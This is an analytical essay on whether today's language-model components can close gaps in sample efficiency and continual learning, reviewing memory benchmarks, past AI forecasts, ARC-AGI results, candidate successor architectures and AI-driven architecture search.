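Sutskever made a broader complaint to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalise is to apply what one has learned to new cases. He described a user asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

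Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that developers make the problem worse by designing reinforcement-learning tasks to resemble the benchmarks they want to score well on.

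He accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, since those abilities mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain, so if people learn them quickly and reliably, he reasons, people probably have a better way of learning. He says he has ideas about what it is but would not discuss them. He also says neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make that way of learning harder to copy.

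The argument has a gap, because a recent skill can draw on old abilities. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game. Players finished in under two minutes with ordinary graphics, but took more than twenty when the ladders, enemies and other objects were disguised. Much of their speed with ordinary graphics came from knowledge they brought to the game, whether inherited or learned in childhood, rather than from a faster way of learning new rules.

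Sutskever was also giving an informed impression rather than a measurement, and the evidence since then is mixed. Cheng's group found that training on mathematics did not reliably improve other skills, which fits his view. But GPT-6 Astra, with its memory switched on, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. That result is hard to reconcile with his phrase "dramatically worse", at least for short tasks with clear feedback.

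### Does the gap matter?

Patel himself replies that a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never repay the cost of that training, but a model can use what it learned in billions of sessions. If training costs $10 billion and the model handles 100 billion sessions, the training cost is 10 cents per session.

Paying experts to write training examples works for common tasks, where many customers share the cost, but not for rare ones. Suppose a model needs a thousand expert-written examples, at $100 each, to learn one company's filing rules. That company would have to pay the full $100,000, though a new employee might learn the rules from a dozen examples. Low sample efficiency is therefore most expensive for work specific to one employer.

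A different reply is that models already learn quickly within their context. A model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool once and then use it correctly, without changing its weights. The ARC-AGI-3 result is the best evidence for this. It is weaker evidence that models can learn a job this way, since that takes months and requires retaining lessons between sessions.

*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's number but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". Pre-training is wasteful, but developers do it once, and the resulting model can go on to learn other things. On this view, the fair comparison is between an educated adult and a trained model, each learning something new.

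That seems right for learning from context, but learning through the weights remains inefficient even after pre-training. Patel notes that reinforcement learning takes hundreds to thousands of attempts per problem, where a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on reinforcement learning estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. So the gap with human learners shrinks or disappears when the material fits into a session, but remains large when the model has to learn it through its weights.

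### Why developers freeze the weights

Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has misled people here, because humans lack most of the knowledge it implies and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines releasing an AI like a brilliant 15-year-old, which then learns to be a doctor or a programmer. Patel's estimate of how many office jobs today's models could replace is low because he considers learning on the job so important.

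Developers have practical reasons for not letting models update their weights after deployment. A company serves many customers from the same weights. If each customer's copy changed separately, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 2.8 terabytes of storage per customer, even at one byte per weight. If all customers changed a single shared copy, one customer's secrets could turn up in another's answers, and a malicious user could teach the model something harmful. Safety tests would also go out of date, because the model in use would no longer be the one that passed them. The model would also get little feedback to learn from, since users rarely say whether an answer was right.

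Even with good feedback, new training can erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It then trains only on a new task, answering 3 for the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error and stays at 1. Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3, so the model now answers 4 instead of 2 on the old task.

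Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks. Gradient descent didn't find them because the new data contained no information about the old task. Gradient descent does find these weights when training mixes both examples.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this effect to 1989 and lists four kinds of remedy that researchers developed for deep networks in 2016 and 2017. Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Distillation trains the updated network to keep giving its old answers on old kinds of input. Expansion adds new weights for new tasks. Newer methods keep the main network fixed and train only a small set of extra weights.

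### Remedies, from shallow to deep

**Long context.** The simplest remedy is to keep everything that has happened in the model's input. This uses the model as it is (level 1 of the five levels of change), although lengthening the context window often requires new kinds of attention (level 4). A longer history takes more computing resources and contains more irrelevant or outdated material that the model has to ignore.

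**Notes and retrieval.** At level 2, a harness saves notes and retrieves those that look relevant. It usually does this by converting each note into a vector and picking those closest to the current request. But a note can be relevant without resembling the request. For example, a note saying that the finance team closes its books on the 25th matters for scheduling a software update, though the note and the request share almost no words. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the poor performance of existing memory systems to this reliance on similarity and to their failure to record what caused what. Finding the note may not be enough either. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tested seven memory systems on 400 tasks in which an agent had to fill in a tool's settings from what a user had mentioned long before, and found all seven inadequate.

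**Periodic retraining.** Developers can add experience from deployment to the old data for the next training run. This is replay on a large scale, at level 3, and it largely avoids forgetting. It is slow, and it only suits lessons that can be shared with every customer, which excludes what one company's agent learned about that company's clients.

An adapter adds two thin matrices beside a large one and trains only those. For a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, an adapter 16 columns wide adds about 393,000 weights, or 0.26% of the number in the matrix, which makes it practical to keep a separate version for each customer. Adapters do not prevent forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on older questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all weights and by 71% with an adapter. It fell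 by only 11% when the model had a large table of memory slots and training changed only the slots most specific to the new facts. Adapters are level 3 if a developer trains them between releases. The memory table is level 4 because it also adds a component.

**Test-time training** changes a model's weights while the model is working. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon and colleagues let a model keep training on next-token prediction as it reads a long text, which compresses the text into some of the model's weights. The model uses the layers of an ordinary transformer with sliding-window attention, but this is still level 5 of the five levels because the way of learning has changed.

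**Learned memory.** Titans, which Google researchers published at the end of 2024, builds such updates into the design. It adds a small network M that serves as memory. For each token, M should return the value v when given the key k, and its error is ‖M(k) − v‖². The memory then changes by

S ← ηS − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²
M ← (1 − α)M + S

Surprising tokens produce large gradients, so they change the memory most. The term ηS carries some of that surprise over to later tokens, and α lets old content fade. Training determines how the model computes η, θ and α.

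If M is a single matrix and η is zero, this rule is close to that of Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses in most of its layers. Large commercial models therefore already contain layers that take a gradient step for every token. But the memory normally starts afresh with each new text, so these models don't learn on the job in this way. As a layer, Titans fits level 4, and it would be level 5 if its memory carried over from one job to the next.

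**Nested learning**, from some of the same researchers in 2025, treats a whole model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Attention adapts at every token, while ordinary weights never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds blocks that update at rates between these two extremes. The slower blocks can store lasting lessons, which makes those lessons harder to overwrite. This is a level 5 change. The published models had at most about 1.3 billion weights, and the tests mostly measured prediction, simple reasoning and recall from long texts, so the results are little guide to how a commercial-size system would perform after a month of office work.

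### What memory added in the tests of 2026

A high score late in a sequence of tasks is weak evidence that a model learned from the earlier ones, because the later tasks may be easier or the model may have been good at them from the start. The best experiments therefore run the same model twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every task. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that its best system passed 47.7% of 600 linked assignments, but it has no fresh-start run, so its results don't show how much of that score came from learning.

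Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed tasks with hidden regularities that a system can discover only by doing them. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and inconsistent price formats. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so part of what the agent knows becomes wrong. The researchers measure

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

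A system that scores 0.2 out of 1 from a fresh start and 0.4 with experience has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, had a gain of 25.4%. Dedicated memory systems generally did worse, and the most expensive one gained 8.6%. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback contradicted them. On three of the six kinds of task, the best system hardly learned. The models tested are now several generations old.

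*SCLATE*, by Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple (2026), tested a longer period, simulating 30 workdays with a clock that skips the idle hours. It compared ten models with and without memory. In Claude Code, the built-in memory raised every model's accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points, with an average gain of 12.6. External memory systems did not reliably do better than the built-in memory. Because the figures are averages over all 30 workdays, they show that memory helps, but not that an agent keeps improving. Some of the benefit may come just from knowing facts that the user had already mentioned.

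In research work, experience improved agents' speed more than the quality of their results. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the allotted time, agents with experience led those starting fresh by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small final difference could be chance, but the early lead is too large and consistent for chance to explain.

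Experience can also make models perform worse. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran up to 40 ordinary benchmark tasks in one session. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when they started each task fresh, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. All three wrote less, by up to 60%, because they reused scripts and skipped files they had already read. But one agent had written a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and the limit carried over to later tasks. All three models also did worse on coding when they kept more history, with a context window of a million tokens instead of 200,000.

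### What training on long sessions changed

Froger and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training a Meta model of 30 billion weights, whose score on coding tasks fell 20.2 points when it worked through them in one session. After ordinary reinforcement learning on separate assistant tasks, the drop was still 21.9 points. They then arranged the same 9,600 tasks in groups of six, put each group after a long earlier history, and rewarded the model partly for how well it did on later tasks. This reduced the drop to 6.0 points, although the training included no coding. The trained model was still running tests late in the session, when the original had almost stopped.

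This is evidence against the idea that poor use of experience is built into the transformer, since only the training changed and the layers stayed the same. The training also had low sample efficiency, taking about 230,000 attempts (eight per task over three passes) to teach something that most people would need to hear once or twice. And although the model learned to handle its history better, it did not learn to put that history into its weights.

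Existing components have therefore narrowed the gap in continual learning, mostly at levels 2 and 3. The case that they have done so in sample efficiency is weaker. Learning within a session now rivals human learning on some tasks, but there is little sign that models can be trained by updating their weights on nearly as few examples as a person needs.

A low score on one of these benchmarks can't show that the components have reached their limit, because the next model may do better. Stronger evidence would come from following several generations of models through months of the same real job, alongside newly hired people, and comparing each model with a copy that has no experience of the job. Suppose the inexperienced copies scored higher with each generation while the gain from experience stayed flat, even after developers had trained the models on long sessions and retrained them on what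 happened at work. If a system that learns in a different way then improved steadily with the same experience and similar compute, the case for needing something new would be very strong. Without such a system, the flat gain could still mean that nobody had found the right training.

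## Predictions of a plateau and the search for a successor

Nobody has yet followed several generations of models through the same job in this way, but there is a record of forecasts. Before ChatGPT appeared, critics were already naming things they said language models would never do. Many of those forecasts, and some from optimists, are now old enough to check.

### A record of forecasts

| Forecast | Claim | Fair test | Outcome by December 2026 |
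|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so people should stop training radiologists | Whether hospitals need fewer radiologists | Missed; hospitals still train them |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million driverless Tesla taxis will be on the road in 2020 | Counting them | Missed; a small service began in 2025 |
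| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model, even a "GPT-5000", that pushing a table moves the object on it | Many differently worded questions of this kind | Wrong; chatbots answer them routinely |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | Whether newer models stop improving on tests written after the claim | Wrong about ability, partly right about reliability |
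| Gary Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029 AI will manage fewer than three of five named tasks | The tasks themselves | Open |
| François Chollet, June 2024 | Progress towards general intelligence "has stalled" and needs new ideas | His own puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 | Scores jumped six months later, after a change in training |
| Press reports, November 2024 | Larger pre-training runs are bringing smaller gains | The loss of later base models | Right about one model, wrong as a lasting trend |
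| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | What the leading products run on in January 2030 | Open, with no sign of it so far |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | The share across the whole industry in September 2025 | Missed, except inside some AI companies |

Marcus's essay in Nautilus, which said that deep learning was hitting a wall, gave no date or benchmark, so it was hard to prove wrong. He argued that scaling laws are observed regularities that may stop holding, and that the quantities they predict don't measure comprehension. Two months later he made a much better forecast, based on five tasks: following a film and explaining its characters' motives, doing the same for a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from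 a plain description, and turning arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra's 17-hour formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof comes close to the last of these. The cooking task looks out of reach for now, since robots still struggle to use an air fryer.

LeCun believed that no text states what happens to an object on a moving table. He may have been right, but his example failed because a model can infer the answer from millions of sentences about spilled drinks and removal vans. His broader argument, that a small chance of error at each token must ruin any long answer, assumes that the model can't notice and correct an error.

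The reports of November 2024 drew on inside information. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 71% on GPQA and 37% on AIME, compared with 54% and 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, scored 80% and 87%. Pre-training had still improved the model considerably, but it looked like a failure because reasoning training had brought a larger improvement at a lower price. The loss of OpenAI's base models has since fallen further and faster.

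The optimists Hinton, Musk and Amodei were mostly wrong about how quickly a technology would spread or become dependable, while the critics were mostly wrong about what it would be able to do. A forecaster would have done well over these ten years by believing the optimists about ability and the critics about deployment.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed his puzzles to separate reasoning from memory. He published the first set in 2019, when he worked at Google. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The rules use only ideas that a small child has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones helps little.

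For years language models did poorly on the test, as Chollet intended. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024, although it was far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything else. Chollet based his June 2024 claim that progress had stalled on these results. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet's organisation disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on some of the public training puzzles. The version that went on sale cost less to run and scored 53%.

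An earlier result had suggested that the standard components could do better. In the 2024 prize contest, the winning team scored 53.5% with an ordinary open language model of 8 billion weights. The team trained it further on puzzles of this kind, then used test-time training on the examples in each new puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first set but harder rules. Some puzzles combine several rules, and in others a rule depends on context or a coloured shape stands for something else. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Chollet had predicted that o3 would score under 30% on it even with a great deal of compute, and the released o3 scored 3%. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, about fifteen months after ARC-AGI-2 came out, whereas the first set had lasted five years.

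It is unclear how much this supports either side. A puzzle set that goes unsolved for five years and is then solved within months is poor evidence of a permanent limit, but high scores also become less informative once developers target a test. Stanford HAI says more generally that AI is progressing faster than the evaluations meant to measure it, and that doubts about their reliability are growing.

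### Did reasoning models refute the critics?

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and wrote that running GPT-4 with more compute could not have produced its results, which he took to show that architecture is everything. By "architecture" he meant the whole procedure, including the search through chains of reasoning, which he described as a form of program search guided by deep learning. The network in o3 needed no new kind of layer. Marcus went further in July 2025, arguing that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him because they use code interpreters, and code is the kind of symbol manipulation he had always recommended.

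This view has some merit. Chollet called for new ideas, and one has since appeared. Every leading laboratory now adds reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools to pre-training, which is evidence against any claim made in 2023 that larger pre-training runs would be enough by themselves.

The critics' stronger claims held up much less well. LeCun had called language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI, meaning that work on them led away from that goal. The reasoning models are language models, and their training combined older methods. Researchers had prompted models to reason step by step since 2022, and the basic reinforcement-learning method dates from the early 1990s. Among the five levels of change, this was further training, well short of a new architecture.

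Whether a critic was right depends on what the critic said in advance. If any addition to a pre-trained model counts as the missing ingredient, no success of language models could count against the claim that they lack one. Chollet does best by this standard, because he named program search beforehand and his next prediction included a number. Marcus had asked for symbols inside the system's reasoning, and a model that calls a Python script is at most a loose version of that.

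OpenAI announced o1 two months before reports that pre-training was slowing. People outside the laboratories never saw a year in which models stopped improving, because the next method was already working when results from pre-training became disappointing.

### What experts expect

Critics most often cite a figure from a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and a small minority worked at the laboratories that build the largest models. Respondents chose to take part, so they are not a random sample of the field.

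Respondents might have taken "current approaches" to mean only bigger pre-training runs, or might have included reasoning models, most of which didn't exist yet. The question was also about whether these approaches would ever reach general intelligence, with no date set. Someone who expected models to improve for another decade and transform office work, but still fall short of general intelligence, would be among the 76%. The survey is therefore evidence that researchers doubt these methods are sufficient, but it provides very little evidence about a plateau.

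The dates researchers forecast have also changed quickly. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the answer to the same question a year before. Such a large shift in one year suggests that the forecasts rested on little evidence.

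A panel of 12 experts for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, reported in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the last five years, but finds that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference-time compute. According to Constantin, the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

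Constantin's headline that scaling is "running out of road" is stronger than the panel's own account. The panel describes a shift from one way of using compute to another, and its last conclusion is that five more years at the current pace should surprise people as much as the last five did. The panel members also warn that their text "will be out of date by the time you read it". What they write about constraints fits the projections for human text and chip supply better than the results so far, since pre-training loss fell faster in 2026 than before.

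Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind holds a position between the camps. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said developers must push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, because it will be at least a key component of the final system and could be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs comparable to the transformer might be needed. His laboratory can pursue both scaling and new breakthroughs, and his view is compatible with almost any outcome. His view is still informative because he heads a company with so much invested in scaling and doesn't think scaling is clearly enough.

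### The main candidates

**World models.** LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion to build world models that a system can plan with. V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta published in June 2025, shows how this might work. Training hides part of a video. One network, E, converts the visible part x into vectors, and a second, P, predicts from them the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the first network, Ē, gives for the hidden part y. The loss is the distance

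‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

The model has to predict only a summary of what is there, not details such as every leaf on a tree. Without a safeguard, it could reach zero loss by giving every video the same vector. Training avoids this in practice by computing the targets with a copy of the encoder that is updated slowly and receives no gradient.

To control a robot, the researchers add the robot's actions to the predictor's input. The system predicts the outcomes of many short sequences of actions, picks the sequence whose outcome is closest to the vector of a goal picture, carries out the first action and repeats the process. V-JEPA 2 has about 1.2 billion weights and was trained on more than a million hours of video, plus 62 hours of robot recordings. In unfamiliar laboratories, it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, which is a good result for so little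 robot data, though the task is simple. Both of V-JEPA 2's networks are transformers. LeCun's proposal changes the training objective and the way the system chooses actions but keeps the existing layers, so its success would count in their favour.

**Designs without attention.** State-space models and other networks with a fixed-size memory replace the transformer's attention layers. In the most careful comparison at a reasonable size, published in 2024, NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of the same text. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy from their input, for example by looking up a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers were attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Developers have since built much larger hybrids,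 so if hybrids are the transformer's successor, they have arrived gradually, and their benefit so far has mostly been lower cost.

**Latent reasoning.** A reasoning model that writes out its steps has to express each one in tokens, which hold much less information than the vectors they are computed from. GPT-3 chooses each token from 50,257 options, so a token conveys at most 15.6 bits. The vector behind that choice has 12,288 numbers, or nearly 200,000 bits at 16 bits per number. In latent reasoning, the model works on the vectors directly, either by feeding the final vector back as the next input or by running some layers repeatedly. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model of 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens so that it could repeat its middle layers as often as needed. Its scores on reasoning tests kept rising until it was doing as much computation per token as a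 model of 50 billion weights.

Much smaller networks have done surprisingly well on Chollet's puzzles in this way. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, but it learned only to solve puzzles. At commercial size, looped models such as GLM-5.4 already use a mild form of this method. But repeated passes are hard to run in parallel during training, and such models are harder to supervise because people can't read vectors.

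**Core Automation.** Jerry Tworek, who helped lead the work on reasoning models at OpenAI, left in January 2026. The Information reported that month that he was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for a company called Core Automation. He planned a model that would keep learning from its experience in use and need about a hundredth of the data that current models do. He was prepared to replace the transformer, and perhaps gradient descent, and to merge the separate stages of training into one. The plan came with no results. It is more radical than the other three candidates because it would change both the layers and the way the model learns. It also directly targets sample efficiency and continual learning, the two weaknesses on which current components have shown the least progress.

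None of these has beaten a leading language model at general work. That is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because none has received comparable funding.

### How long until the next transformer?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offered a way in May 2026 to put a number on the wait without knowing anything about the candidates. Suppose a method has been the best for T years and will last L years in all. If today is a random moment in its reign, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An equal advance comes within the next t years if L is at most T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The probability of that is

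1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equal advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. He is responding to people who argue that general intelligence is far off because it needs a new paradigm, which doesn't follow if new paradigms arrive this often.

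The rule is sensitive to what counts as equal.

| Last comparable advance | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

All three events are on Alexander's list of landmarks. He starts from the transformer because the critics think the field went wrong there. That choice is fair in an argument with them, but it is not a measurement. The exact form of the rule matters less over short periods. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate of one such advance every nine years would estimate a 28% chance of at least one in the next three years.

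A rule based on so little evidence can also mislead. Anyone applying it in 2018, when the transformer was a year old, would have given an 89% chance that an equal advance would arrive by 2026. Whether such an advance did arrive depends, again, on how highly one rates reasoning training. An advance as large as the transformer also might not be the one general intelligence requires. If half of such advances would remove the obstacle a critic has in mind, the 25% chance falls to 12.5%.

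Alexander answers two further objections. The first is that the next idea should take longer to find because researchers find the easy ones first. He replies that the number of researchers also grows, which usually cancels this out. The second is that a new idea could take years to put into use. He expects little delay. The transformer took five years to reach ChatGPT mostly because companies had to build up their computing power, which they now have. Both replies are reasonable, but each has a weak point.

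### The cost of finding a gain that appears only at scale

The reply about delay assumes that someone has already recognised the new method. A successor's advantage might grow with compute, as the transformer's apparently did. Suppose a new design is only 70% as compute-efficient as a good transformer in a test run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows as the tenth root of compute. A laboratory that ran only this small test would reject the design. Yet it would draw level at about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at Grok 4's scale it would match a transformer trained with more than three times the compute.

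Larger tests are expensive. Training a model of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 540 hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, or about $1,100 at $2 an hour. At the same rates, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.4 million, and one the size of Grok 4's about $700 million. Testing a thousand ideas would therefore cost a company roughly a million dollars at the smallest of these sizes and $1.4 billion at the middle one. Fitting a curve through several small runs helps predict how a design will perform at larger sizes, as long as its behaviour doesn't change at those sizes and somebody tunes each run properly.

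A stall could also speed up the search. Alexander observes that laboratories have little reason to gamble on new paradigms while scaling up language models still improves results. In many of the nine years so far, hardly anybody with a large budget was looking for a successor.

### Whether researchers are looking in enough places

The reply about easy ideas assumes that more researchers means more search. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally attention was spread across keywords each year, using a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords get equal attention and approaches 1 if one gets nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed flat through the rise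 of the web and of deep learning, then climbed from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55%. Of the 918,862 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% were into AI.

They then treated every established noun as an idea that can appear, disappear and return. After AlexNet in 2012, the transformer, and large language models, the number of active ideas each time grew towards a ceiling and later dropped below it. Each ceiling was higher than the last, and the drop was steeper after the transformer than after AlexNet. In their interpretation, a breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas needed to build the next one. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold.

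If they are right, adding researchers doesn't keep the time between advances constant, and Alexander's rule is too optimistic. But the evidence is thin. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) objects that a noun is not an idea, since people can describe a new method in old words, and that the transformer's rise coincided with a flood of money and computing power, so Lu and colleagues can't isolate the transformer as the cause. Most research inside companies is also missing from the data. Lu and colleagues concede that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion about language models. The problem is worse because they count a noun only after it has appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, which the newest nouns have had little time to do.

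The study is also hard to use for forecasting a successor because it measures narrowing across all of computer science. Researchers who leave databases for AI make computer science less varied, but they also add to the number of people who might improve on the transformer, and they bring other ways of thinking with them. Lu and colleagues find that AI's lead over other subfields in producing new ideas widened with each breakthrough. A better test would be whether alternatives to attention make up a shrinking share of papers on network design.

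### Letting AI look for the successor

Automated research could try far more designs than people have time for. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system called ASI-Arch that proposes a layer, writes the code, trains a small model and studies the result before proposing the next. They set it to improve DeltaNet, a linear-attention design. In 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million weights, 1,350 designs beat the original. The researchers tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights, and 105 set new records in their comparison. They trained the best five at 1.3 billion. (*ASI-Evolve*, a paper of 2026, gives the same figures of 1,773 and 105, so it is probably not a second success.)

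The strongest design averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for the human-designed Mamba-2. Gated DeltaNet, which was meant to improve on DeltaNet, scored only 50.5%, and most of that shortfall came from a single set of yes-or-no questions. Yet Alibaba chose Gated DeltaNet for most of the layers in Qwen3.5. Either the small test ranks designs in the wrong order or a difference of one percentage point is within the noise, and neither is encouraging for a search that depends on such tests.

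A newer system used a stronger model and far fewer trials. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents, all copies of GPT-6 Astra, different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and let them work through 80 rounds of proposals. Each agent kept private notes and could read everyone's results. The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, whose memory is a matrix. One agent added a vector that stores what is common to all queries, and others refined how the network updates it. A change that made the results worse led another agent to reverse the order of two updates, which produced the best design.

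The agents had searched with models of 150 million weights, and the design was still ahead at 1.3 billion, where it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category for the same training compute. Its average on common-sense questions rose from 52.7% to 54.5%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell from 16.05 to 15.74. That is a drop of 0.02 in the loss, very roughly what 20% more compute would give under Hoffmann's formula. When the agents lacked different backgrounds, they found their best design in round 22 and then stopped improving, while the full team found its best one in round 68.

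These systems refine one component. Liu and colleagues fixed the depth, the width and the feed-forward layers in advance, and their agents could change only the part that moves information between tokens. ASI-Arch's creators classified about half of its design ideas as coming from a library of some 100 human papers. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that language models' proposals are often biased towards a narrow set of patterns from their training data. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) found that language models' proposals improve a design quickly and then stop helping, after which a conventional search over combinations of parts improved it further.

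Given what models have recently done in mathematics, we shouldn't rule out that they could have original ideas about architecture, but those ideas would be harder to test. With a proof checker, a model can find out within hours whether a strange mathematical idea works. Testing a strange architecture takes a training run large enough to reveal its advantage, which is expensive no matter how many clever agents are available.

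### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam has argued that AI research on AI faces diminishing returns at every step. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop in which better AI builds still better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments grew by only 60%. If that relation held generally, each tenfold increase in tokens would yield roughly 25% more experiments. A follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), adds that running many agents in parallel mainly makes work faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly or stop. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

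Searching for a new architecture requires experiments, so the OpenAI figure is directly relevant. But it doesn't show that the extra tokens were wasted, because it counts experiments without measuring how well they were chosen, and better-chosen experiments could be worth more than additional ones.

Newer evidence also goes against his view that research isn't accelerating. METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis,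 and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't properly check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Naam's threshold is also higher than this question requires. A self-sustaining loop would need a series of breakthroughs, each making the next easier, but finding a successor to the transformer requires only one, and people could then do the remaining work. Doubling the pace of research for a few years would make that breakthrough more likely even if the loop never became self-sustaining, provided that some of the extra effort went into large tests of unfamiliar designs. There is no public information on how much of the extra effort goes into such tests.
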